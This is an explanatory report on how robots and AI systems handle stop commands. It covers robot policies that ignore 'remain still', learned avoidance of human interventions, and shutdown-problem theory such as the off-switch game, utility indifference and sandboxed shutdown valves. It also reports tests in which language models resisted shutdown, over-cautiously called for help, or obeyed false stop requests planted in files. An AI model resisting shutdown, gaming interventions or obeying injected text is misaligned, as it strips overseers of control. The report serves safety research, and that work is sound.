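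On six household and workshop tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, robots using real-time chunking got more done per minute than robots that paused. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds made no difference to them. Averaging overlapping chunks failed under the same delays because the arms shook enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. But these tests measured how fast the robots finished their tasks, and nobody changed the instruction halfway.

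Real-time chunking may even work against a new command, because it keeps the motion smooth by pulling the new chunk towards the old one. At the setting in the last row, the formula applies over 90% of the full pull to the first action that the new chunk can change, and less to later ones. This prevents jerks when the task stays the same, but an operator who says "stop" wants the robot to abandon the old plan. The software should discard the old chunk whenever the instruction changes, even if this causes a jolt.

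The term "real-time" can mislead buyers. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) explains that a robot meets the usual definition if it always has a next action ready. The definition does not limit how old the information behind that action can be.

Researchers have been shortening the delay in several ways. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four methods under delays of up to 20 control steps. Among those that require extra training, the most robust was a version of real-time chunking that simulates the delay during training and adds no computation when the robot runs.

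*πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026) splits the robot's inputs into two channels. Joint positions reach the motion policy every 40 milliseconds, so it updates its actions about four times as often as the original model. Images and language take longer to process, so they arrive through a slower background channel. As a result, the robot can respond faster to an object slipping in its grip than to a person telling it to let go.

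*FASTER* (2026) presents another method for faster reactions, but warns that the method doesn't correct errors in how the underlying model connects words to actions. If the model responds to "stop" with the wrong movement, a faster reaction only makes that movement start sooner.

### Whether the words change the behaviour

The simplest way to test whether a robot policy follows its instructions is to change them and observe what the robot does. *DeRail* (2026) did this with five policies on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. It replaced every instruction with "remain still" and counted how often the robot completed the original task anyway. It also tested the policies with the original instructions but with a plain colour in place of the camera images.

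| Policy | Normal inputs | Told to "remain still" | No usable image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 19.3% | 1.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 55.6% | 1.9% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 58.7% | 0.1% |

A robot that stayed still would score zero in the middle column. Four of the five policies completed about half the tasks, apparently because they could infer the task from the scene. In one of the four LIBERO task sets, all ten tasks share the same scene, so the picture doesn't show which one the robot should do. Success there fell to between 2% and 13%. The robots that failed often carried out a different task instead of staying still, so they weren't necessarily obeying.

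The policies may have failed to obey "remain still" because nobody had taught them what it means. To test this, the researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 examples of keeping still, then gave it the command partway through a task 50 times. They also discarded any actions left in the current chunk, so the delays described above can't explain the result. Over the next 100 steps, about five seconds, the robot's hand travelled 41 cm on average and ended up an average of 23 cm from where it had been when the command came, and never less than 10 cm.

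In a further test, OpenVLA-OFT received the command to remain still when the hand was already approaching a bowl, and it picked up the bowl 20 times out of 20. It still did so 17 times when the researchers hid everything except the robot and the bowl. But it never picked up the bowl when they kept showing it the camera images from the start of the task, before the hand had moved towards the bowl. In the training data, a hand close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, and the policy seems to have ignored the command because it had learned this pattern more firmly.

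These results come from simulations, and the stop training covered one policy and a small number of examples, so better training might work. But VITA-E shows that a motion policy doesn't need to learn to keep still if something else can interrupt it. Ideally, that would be a stop circuit outside the model.

Other studies show that language does have some influence. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success in all four models it tested, while swapping a single noun generally had less effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that the models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted little to abstract rewording or to the names of objects that weren't there, but strongly to empty instructions and to words for directions.

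Instructions matter less to a learned policy when the image already reveals the task. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a robot does what people tell it to. *LA4VLA* (2026) found that an image that conflicts with the instruction can make a policy's movements deviate from it.

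The most plausible explanation is that these policies use an instruction mainly to choose among movements they have already learned. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that a policy given altered instructions performed other tasks from its training, even when these didn't satisfy the request. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that current policies are consistently weak at following instructions about how to do a task, as opposed to which task to do. It suggests that training is responsible, since the instruction usually names the task once while the robot's movements keep changing. Such a policy has difficulty following commands like "stop" and "more gently" because neither names a task.

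### Changing the task halfway

*ReSteer* (2026) argues that people should be able to interrupt a robot policy through language. Current policies become harder to redirect as the task proceeds. In *DeRail*'s tests on LIBERO, π0.5 completed the new task 90% of the time if the instruction changed after 10 steps, but 34% if it changed after 25. OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate fell from 41% to 12%.

The researchers propose a correction that needs no retraining. Suppose a robot is moving towards a red block when the operator asks for the blue one. The software asks the policy for two actions from the same camera image, one for "blue" and one for "red", and moves the first further away from the second:

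*a*′ = *a* + *λ* Σ (*a* − *aᵢ*)/*dᵢ*

Here *a* is the action for the new task, *aᵢ* is the action for another task that might interfere, and *dᵢ* is the hand's distance from the recorded paths of that other task. The correction is stronger when the hand is closer to those paths. The designer sets the overall strength, *λ*.

If the policy would move the hand 3 cm left for "red" and 1 cm left for "blue", it still heads for the wrong block when told "blue". The "blue" action is 2 cm to the right of the "red" one. Adding that difference to the "blue" action with a total weight of 1 moves the hand 1 cm right, towards the blue block.

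On a second set of simulated tasks, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% when the change came midway through the approach, but only from 0.8% to 14.2% when it came near the end. The method also needs a list of the tasks that might interfere and recordings of the robot doing them, which a factory is more likely to have than a household.

### Asking, recovering and calling for help

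*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can tell when a robot should interrupt its own task. The benchmark has 1,092 decisions based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of images from a task in progress. For each decision, the model chooses one of six responses, the last two of which apply only to sequences. The examples in this table are invented.

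| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Carry an empty cup to the sink |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Put bleach in the soup |
| Clarify | Essential information is missing | "Bring my pills", with two bottles on the shelf |
| Constrain | The task is safe with precautions | Hand over a knife, handle first |
| Recover | Something went wrong, but the robot can fix it | Try again after missing a grasp |
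| Escalate | A person has to step in | Spilled water is spreading towards a live socket |

To score, a model must choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The last column below shows how often it failed to choose "proceed" in a sequence where that was the right response.

| Model | Single images | Sequences | Safe sequences held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 42.1% |
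| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 71.9% |

Even the best models got about four in ten decisions wrong. Many of their errors were needless caution, which is annoying but seldom dangerous. A more worrying weakness is that they could recognise a risk but fail to propose an adequate response. GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling was inadequate in 27.1% of the cases where it correctly decided that a sequence called for precautions and named the right risk.

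Models differ most in when they call for human help. The larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tried to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed human help. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 5.7%, but it called for help in 22.2% of the cases it could have handled.

Before safety training, the small Qwen model tried to recover in 52.8% of the cases that needed a person, and afterwards in none. But its needless calls for help rose from 7.1% to 55.6% of recoverable cases. This is probably a good trade for a robot with an attendant in the same room. It is a much worse one for a fleet that relies on a few remote staff, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout, because needless calls delay urgent ones.

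The scenes come from AI-generated video, since staging real accidents would be dangerous, and another AI model graded the risk descriptions and proposed actions. Independent experts who labelled a sample of the cases agreed with the benchmark's choice of response more than 90% of the time, so the answer key seems reasonable. The benchmark tests only decisions, so it doesn't show whether a robot's motion policy would carry out a correct decision to halt.

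### What a robot learns from being stopped

If a robot keeps learning while people use it, every interruption becomes training data. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a robot stopped mid-trial collects less reward. It may then learn to avoid situations in which people stop it, even though it has no concept of a stop button.

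Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a standard for avoiding this in 2016. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's chosen action with another. Learning is safely interruptible if the robot, despite interruptions during training, ends up with behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the definition lets the probability that an interruption takes effect rise towards 1, so that the robot eventually always complies. The probability has to start lower, or the robot would never learn the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

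Whether a robot meets this standard can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *b*), over all possible actions *b*

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the new situation and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation. Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the robot takes next, even if a person imposed it.

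Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination through a doorway, which earns 10 points, or along a corridor, which takes longer and earns 7. On 80% of its approaches to the doorway, someone takes over and sends it on a long detour that earns 4. The approach itself earns nothing, and later rewards are not discounted.

- **Sarsa** values the approach at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 points. That is less than 7, so the robot learns to take the corridor. It would do so whenever people stopped it more than half the time.
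- **Q-learning** values the approach at 10 points, because going through is still the best action at the doorway. The robot keeps coming back, and people can keep turning it away.

Orseau and Armstrong change Sarsa slightly so that, when a person takes over, the learning rule uses the action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. The imposed detour then no longer lowers the value the robot learns for the approach that led to it.

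The result depends on how the software records an interruption. If the log records the detour as the robot's choice, Q-learning works as described. If it records that the robot chose to go through the doorway but ended up on the detour, then choosing to go through is worth only 5.2 points, and Q-learning avoids the doorway too. The same problem can arise if people hold the robot in place while its software keeps recording attempts to move forward. The robot also has to get through the doorway sometimes, or it can't learn what going through is worth.

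### When an interruption is meant as a lesson

Under safe interruptibility, a robot should learn nothing from being interrupted. That is right when the reason for stopping it is temporary, such as a cleaner mopping behind the doorway this week, but if people stop the robot because they know about a step it keeps falling down, it should learn from the interruption.

Some training methods are designed to learn from human interventions. The simplest has the robot imitate what the person did after taking over, which works if that person was good at the task. RLIF, a reinforcement learning method that Luo, Dong and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't require that skill. It gives the robot a penalty whenever a person intervenes and no reward or penalty otherwise, so the robot can learn from the decision to intervene even if the correction that follows is clumsy.

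With a penalty of 1 point, the approach to the doorway is worth −0.8 and the corridor 0, so even Q-learning sends the robot along the corridor. This is useful if the doorway has a step behind it, but if people were stopping the robot because of a wet floor, it has learned to avoid a route that is fine once the floor dries.

Operators could deal with this by recording why they intervened. A stop should go into the training data as a penalty only if the operator meant "you did that badly" rather than "not now". Operators should record the reason afterwards, so that they don't have to choose between two buttons in an emergency.

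Telling whether the robot has improved is harder. RLIF rewards the robot only for avoiding interventions, so it becomes more skilled only if people intervene whenever it works badly and leave it alone when it works well. Suppose interventions fall from 20 to 5 in every 100 deliveries. The robot may be delivering better, or it may be moving so slowly that nobody bothers to step in. On measuring autonomy, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe or leave the task unfinished.

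Four tests would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Test | If the robot does the task better | If it only avoids interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Count on-time deliveries made without help | The number rises | It stays level or falls |
| Compare supervised and unsupervised runs | The robot behaves the same in both | Old faults return when nobody is watching |
| Block the route where people used to intervene most | It copes with the alternatives | It stalls, or repeats old mistakes elsewhere |
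| Have reviewers mark in recordings where somebody should have intervened | They find few places | They find many that supervisors missed |

The first test is the most important, and it needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the supervisor. For a delivery robot, this could be the arrival time of an undamaged parcel. The second test works only if the robot can detect that it is being supervised, for example by using its camera to detect a person.

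The recordings also help to check the supervisors, who, like drivers of level 2 cars, may stop watching closely. They will then intervene less often even if the robot hasn't changed.

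## Why a machine with goals might avoid being stopped, and proposed remedies

The delivery robot that came to avoid a doorway had only learned which route earned more points. A machine that plans ahead could predict that someone is about to stop it, work out how being stopped would affect its score, and act to prevent the stop.

### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers a machine that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The score could count almost anything, such as parcels delivered. A machine that is off delivers no more parcels, so even without a survival instinct, it would usually choose an action that keeps it running over one that lets somebody turn it off.

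Simple machines don't resist being shut down, because an engineer can program them to stop at the press of a button. The problem arises only when a machine can consider other options, such as disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building a second machine that has no button.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a more general version of the argument, by Turner and colleagues. An agent can enter either of two rooms, which lead to further choices, or a state in which it stays off for good. Suppose the agent could end up in any of five places, including off, and each is equally likely to be the best one for a goal picked at random. Then four goals in five give the agent a reason to avoid being off.

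The general argument's weak point is its assumption that goals are chosen at random, since engineers train machines towards particular goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a related proof for assuming that training has no influence on what a machine does in new situations. He argues that in practice, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. The general argument is therefore a reason to expect some machines to avoid shutdown, but not a basis for estimating how many will.

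Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, states the task for designers in three parts. The machine should:

1. shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the press;
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

An obvious approach is to award the machine points for shutting down on command, but the award has to be the right size. Suppose the machine's normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The machine can also interfere with the button, and doing so always works but takes 1 point off its score. The table shows its expected score for each choice.

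| Award for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 points | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 points | 15 | 9 | 19 |

The machine leaves the button alone only if the award is between 8 and 12 points. Below that range, it does best by preventing the press, and above it, by causing the press. If interfering reduced the machine's score by only 0.1 points, the award would have to be between 9.8 and 10.2. The right award also changes with the value of the machine's normal work, for example when it receives a large order.

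Thornley proves that the difficulty extends beyond any one scoring scheme. Under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent that ranks what it expects to happen with the button unpressed above what it expects with the button pressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite ranking will try to cause it. More patient agents, which give more weight to later results, will give up more to manipulate the button.

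### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose making the machine uncertain about its goal. Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, is known for summing up the shutdown problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has three options:

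- **Act** at once, bypassing the person.
- **Defer**, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then allows it or switches the robot off.
- **Switch itself off.**

Let *U* be the action's value to the person, and let being off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*]. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so deferring is worth:

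E[max(*U*, 0)]

Deferring yields the larger of *U* and 0, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if, given the robot's information, *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

Act: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Defer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The extra 4 points come from the bad outcomes the person prevents. Deferring is worthwhile because the robot learns something about *U* from the person's decision. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

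Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, they allow the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*:

Defer: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. At one setting, the person wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the much worse one only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still defers.

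### When stopping has a cost

The calculation changes if stopping does harm, as when a humanoid falls over. Suppose each stop costs 5 points. The robot pays this cost when the person rightly stops the bad action and when they wrongly stop the good one:

Defer: 8 − 12*e* − 5 × [0.2 × (1 − *e*) + 0.8 × *e*] = 7 − 15*e*

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the limit on the person's error rate drops from one third to one fifth. The limit also depends on how confident the robot is that the action is good.

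| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Highest error rate if stopping is free | Highest error rate if stopping costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 20% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A person who is wrong one time in ten could stop the first robot but not the second, even if stopping had no drawbacks. A robot that is completely certain will let a person stop it only if that person never makes mistakes.

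These results are a good argument for better fallback controllers. A humanoid that can sit down safely loses less when somebody stops it, so it has less reason to bypass a fallible operator. The table also shows the main weakness of this remedy, which depends on how confident the robot is and not on whether it is right. A robot that was 99% confident in a badly mistaken idea of what people want would ignore nearly everyone who tried to correct it.

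Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also note that a machine should not always defer to people. For example, it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. But a car that can decide its passenger is too confused to obey can also misjudge the passenger.

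The game covers a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could get that information another way, its best choice might be to disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the machine each know things that the other doesn't, as when remote staff see less than the car does. Giving them more information can then make the machine defer more or less.

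In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a robot learn what a person wants from the person's choices. They prove that the robot will stay under the supervision of a fallible person only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty, which a neural network that outputs only its best guess doesn't do. They also point out that when developers collect training data by making people choose between two answers they can't really compare, those people may choose differently next time. This makes them look less rational than they are, which gives the machine less reason to defer to them.

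### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would plan to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it gains nothing by interfering.

Soares and colleagues develop the idea with two scores. The normal score, *U*ₙ, measures the machine's work, and the shutdown score, *U*ₛ, measures how well it shuts down. If nobody presses the button, the machine receives *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it receives *U*ₛ plus an adjustment:

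*f* = E[*U*ₙ if nobody presses] − E[*U*ₛ if somebody presses]

When somebody presses the shutdown button, the adjustment adds the reward the machine expected from continuing its work and subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down. The machine therefore expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up even a little reward to make a press more or less likely. The adjustment has roughly the same effect on a machine that plans as safe interruptibility has on one that learns. After a press, the machine can no longer change the adjustment, so its best remaining option is to shut down well.

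However, the adjustment also compensates the machine for having made itself harder to stop. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose it can connect a crane to the shutdown button, but doing so slows the work slightly. The numbers are again invented.

| | Crane connected to the button | Crane not connected |
|---|---|---|
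| Normal score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent gains 1 point by leaving the crane unconnected, so the crane can't be stopped. The agent would lose 1,000 points for this in a shutdown, but the adjustment compensates for the loss. Soares and colleagues think this flaw will be hard to fix because the compensation is central to the method. The flaw is serious in a robot, which may have to maintain its own brakes, radio and stop circuit.

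A second flaw, which may be easier to fix, is that a machine could arrange to have itself shut down whenever its work was going badly. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Its expected score rises to 10, because when the button is pressed, the adjustment gives it the average score from the cases where it isn't. The researchers suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might prevent this.

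### Incomplete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training machines to have no preference about when they shut down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the machine does until shutdown.

Suppose someone might switch off a delivery robot at 1 p.m. or at 5 p.m. The robot prefers delivering ten parcels before a 1 p.m. shutdown to delivering eight. But it has no preference between delivering ten parcels before a 1 p.m. shutdown and forty before a 5 p.m. shutdown, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay the shutdown.

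A lack of preference differs from indifference. If the robot were exactly indifferent between the two days, adding one parcel to the longer day would make it prefer that day and give it a reason to stay on. If it instead has a gap in its preferences, it still prefers neither day after a parcel is added to one of them. Similarly, a person who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician usually still can't choose when one of the salaries rises by a dollar.

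Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent ignore how likely each trajectory length is when choosing what to do. The agent still tries to do well within each length, so it can be useful.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained agents on this idea. According to Thorstad, the agents collected coins in small grid worlds, some of which had a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers scored them on neutrality, which was highest when an agent was equally likely to end up with each possible run length, and on usefulness, which compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in the same time. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

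Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can get a perfect score for usefulness and still do badly. In one example, an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or a hundred if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects a hundred. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 50.5 on average. The loss grows with the number of coins the agent could have reached. Thorstad calls this loss of performance for the sake of safety a "safety tax".

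That drawback may be acceptable if people decide how long the machine runs. But many robots have to keep themselves running, for example by recharging. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a robot that has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time has no reason to go to its charger. The designer would have to count a flat battery as a pause instead, and decide whether each of the other ways the robot can stop working is a shutdown or a pause.

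Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking the shutdown instruction above everything else, so that no amount of useful work can outweigh it. This avoids having to find the right number of points. But Soares and colleagues had already warned about preserving shutdown "at all costs", because a machine might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

### Shutdown safety valves

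In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the machine's main goal, rather than removing its interest in the button. Useful work is its second goal, which it pursues only if it can't get itself switched off. Goldstein and Robinson proposed a similar arrangement in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024).

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments), with its off button in the space between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but make the inner one weak enough that the AI can escape it with any ability that would worry them. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a web page that switches the AI off as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can use puzzles about what other people are thinking.

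The AI keeps working as long as it can't escape, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it escapes and presses the shutdown button, much as a boiler's safety valve opens under high pressure.

Conitzer shows that this would prevent developers from ever creating a dangerous AI if four conditions held:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI that falls between the two before they build anything stronger.
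3. That AI escapes and presses the button at once.
4. Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The first requires the designers to think of every dangerous ability in advance. The fourth is perhaps the hardest to believe because, as he points out, a company whose product keeps switching itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. He also worries that people might come to depend on an AI that one day works out how to switch itself off.

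Soares and colleagues first raised a more basic objection, that a machine that gains from being shut down may do harm on purpose so that people will shut it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious, and Conitzer's design reduces it by making the shutdown button easier to reach than the outside world.

That is harder to arrange for a robot, which usually works near people who can press its emergency stop. Frightening one of them into pressing it would probably be easier than solving a puzzle. The designer could specify that an emergency stop doesn't count towards the goal, but the robot would then lose its chance of achieving the goal whenever somebody pressed it, and so would again have a reason to resist being stopped. Safety valves therefore seem better suited to software in a data centre than to machines that move among people.

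### Whether a machine should always stop

Thornley's definition requires a machine to shut down whenever someone presses the button. Thorstad makes this requirement depend on the situation, because the right response to a stop request may vary. He also drops the rule that a machine must not cause a stop request, since a machine that is about to do great harm should encourage people to stop it.

Thorstad mainly asks whether the shutdown problem supports claims that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. To prevent such a catastrophe, a machine only has to stop when its actions would lead to one. He argues that existing proofs don't show that this is hard to achieve.

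One of his reasons resembles the off-switch game. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be very bad, so a machine that gives weight to human welfare should lower its estimate of how good carrying on would be. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat the unpleasant things it finds on walks but drops them when told to.

A critic could reply that this assumes the machine has learned to give weight to what people want, and people need a stop button most when that training has failed. Thorstad accepts that such failures are possible, but says anyone whose argument relies on them has to argue for them. He is right about the burden of proof, but an engineer designing a stop button has to plan for failures that nobody has shown to be likely.

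Making the requirement depend on circumstances is useful for ordinary robots too. A car on a railway crossing should clear the tracks before it stops, and a humanoid on a staircase may need to reach a landing first. But if the machine decides which circumstances apply, it can get this wrong, like the car that misjudges its passenger. Designers can avoid much of the risk by writing a short list of exceptions in advance.

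### What a body changes

The off-switch game assigns a value of 0 to being off. This choice of scale is harmless as long as being off always has the same value. For a walking humanoid, that value varies because the chance of a safe stop changes from moment to moment. A safe-stoppability monitor could supply the current value. A robot that used the monitor would sometimes have a good reason to delay a stop, but an observer might be unable to tell whether the reason was good or bad.

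Stopping also takes time. In Soares and colleagues' model, the machine observes the button and then takes one final action, which either counts as a shutdown or doesn't. But a robot that needs several seconds to brake and sit down keeps making decisions until it has finished. The problem is harder for their construction agent, which may endanger people nearby if it abandons its machinery at once, but has to keep parts of itself running for hours or days if it first dismantles what it has built. A designer therefore has to specify what the machine may do while it shuts down, and for how long.

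A third difference is that a robot's planner relies on lower layers to carry out its decisions. The planner may accept a stop command while those layers finish an action chunk or don't respond to the command at all. Shutting down the planner can also trigger a fallback, such as flying home, if the controller below it interprets the missing signal as a lost link.

Soares and colleagues require a machine to create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. But a robot's lower controllers are usually in place before its planner starts running, and often come from a different supplier, so a proof about the planner's preferences doesn't apply to them.

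This separation can also help the operator, because a stop circuit that bypasses the planner works whatever the planner's goals are, provided the planner can't interfere with it. In the online essay *The shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that ensuring artificial agents never have the means to resist would be difficult and have significant drawbacks, because people gain a lot by giving them tools such as web access and robot limbs. A robot with arms, for example, could keep a person from reaching a stop button even if its software couldn't disable the button.

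### Tests on language models

Evidence that AI systems avoid shutdown comes mostly from software. In one set of tests, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4.

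Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

In July 2025, the Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that ambiguous instructions could explain such behaviour in the earlier tests, which used only software. The models were told to finish a task and that something would interrupt it, but not which should take priority. According to Thorstad, the avoidance disappeared in all three models the researchers tested once the instructions spelled out how to comply. This convincingly explains much of the behaviour in those tests, but it is less reassuring for robots, because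 people seldom give such clear orders in an emergency.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) reduces one kind of ambiguity by letting the model check a signature to see who sent the stop request. The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a false stop request in a file or database result that the model read. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

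| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models complied more often when they could check the signature, which suggests that doubt about the sender accounts for a lot of apparent resistance. It doesn't account for all of it, because in tests on recordings of real programming sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Those failures made up less than 1% of all the tests on those recordings.

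The models' stated reasons often concerned unfinished work. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish why a model acted as it did. The result fits the theory that a machine may avoid shutdown because it has a task to finish, but also the simpler explanation that training has taught the model to complete whatever it starts.

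The last column shows the opposite danger, which is obeying false requests. Without a way to check the sender, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. A robot that reads text through its camera could have the same weakness, so anyone with a printed sign might be able to stop it.

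## Designing, testing and legally requiring a dependable override

A stop circuit that bypasses the planner still needs a person to trigger it. Engineers can also place a simpler system between the main controller and the motors to take over automatically when the machine is about to become unsafe.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In it, a high-performance controller does the job, and nobody has to prove it safe, so it can be a neural network. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as braking, which engineers can check thoroughly in advance. A monitor connects one of the two controllers to the motors.

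Many times a second, the software goes through the same steps:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the command could take the machine before the next check.
3. If the safe controller could still rescue the machine from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor connects the safe controller instead.

A safety filter edits a command and passes it on, whereas Simplex replaces the controller that produced it.

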